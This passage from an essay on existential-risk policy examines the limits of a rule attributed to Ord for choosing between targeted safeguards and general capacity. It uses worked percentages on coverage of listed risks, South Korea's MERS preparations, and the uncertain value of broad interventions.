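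The rule compares whole programmes of equal cost, but a planner usually has to decide where the next million pounds should go. That depends on what others have already spent, which is why Ord favours targeted work even if the list is incomplete. A planner also rarely has to choose only one programme. On Ord's figures, the two programmes in the example would together remove 53% of all risk if they worked independently. This is less than the sum of 41% and 20% because each programme leaves less risk for the other to prevent.

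A more serious simplification is the assumption that general capacity cuts every risk by the same fraction. Wildavsky and Beckstead value general capacity because it should help against surprises, but people can test it only against dangers they know. Suppose it cuts listed risk by 30% and unlisted risk by only 5%. With coverage of 0.23, it would remove 10.75% of the total risk, while a targeted programme that halves listed risk would remove 11.5%. A planner who measured the 30% and assumed it applied to all risks would wrongly choose general capacity.

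The rule also assumes that targeted safeguards do nothing about unlisted dangers. South Korea's preparations for MERS show that this assumption can be wrong. With coverage of 0.23, a targeted programme that halved listed risk and also cut unlisted risk by a tenth would remove 19.2% of the total, almost as much as a general programme that removed 20%.

The least certain number is usually *b*. The forum article *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives the example of promoting peace. Peace might reduce existential risk in many ways, but each involves a long chain of events, and nobody can say whether the total effect is 1% or 20%. Some forms of general capacity, such as surveillance, could make *b* negative.

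Finally, the rule counts only existential risk. Laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar virus also help with ordinary outbreaks, and a well-run health service saves lives every day. Governments may have good reason to fund both even where *b* is small. Money set aside for existential risk could then go to work that nobody else would fund.
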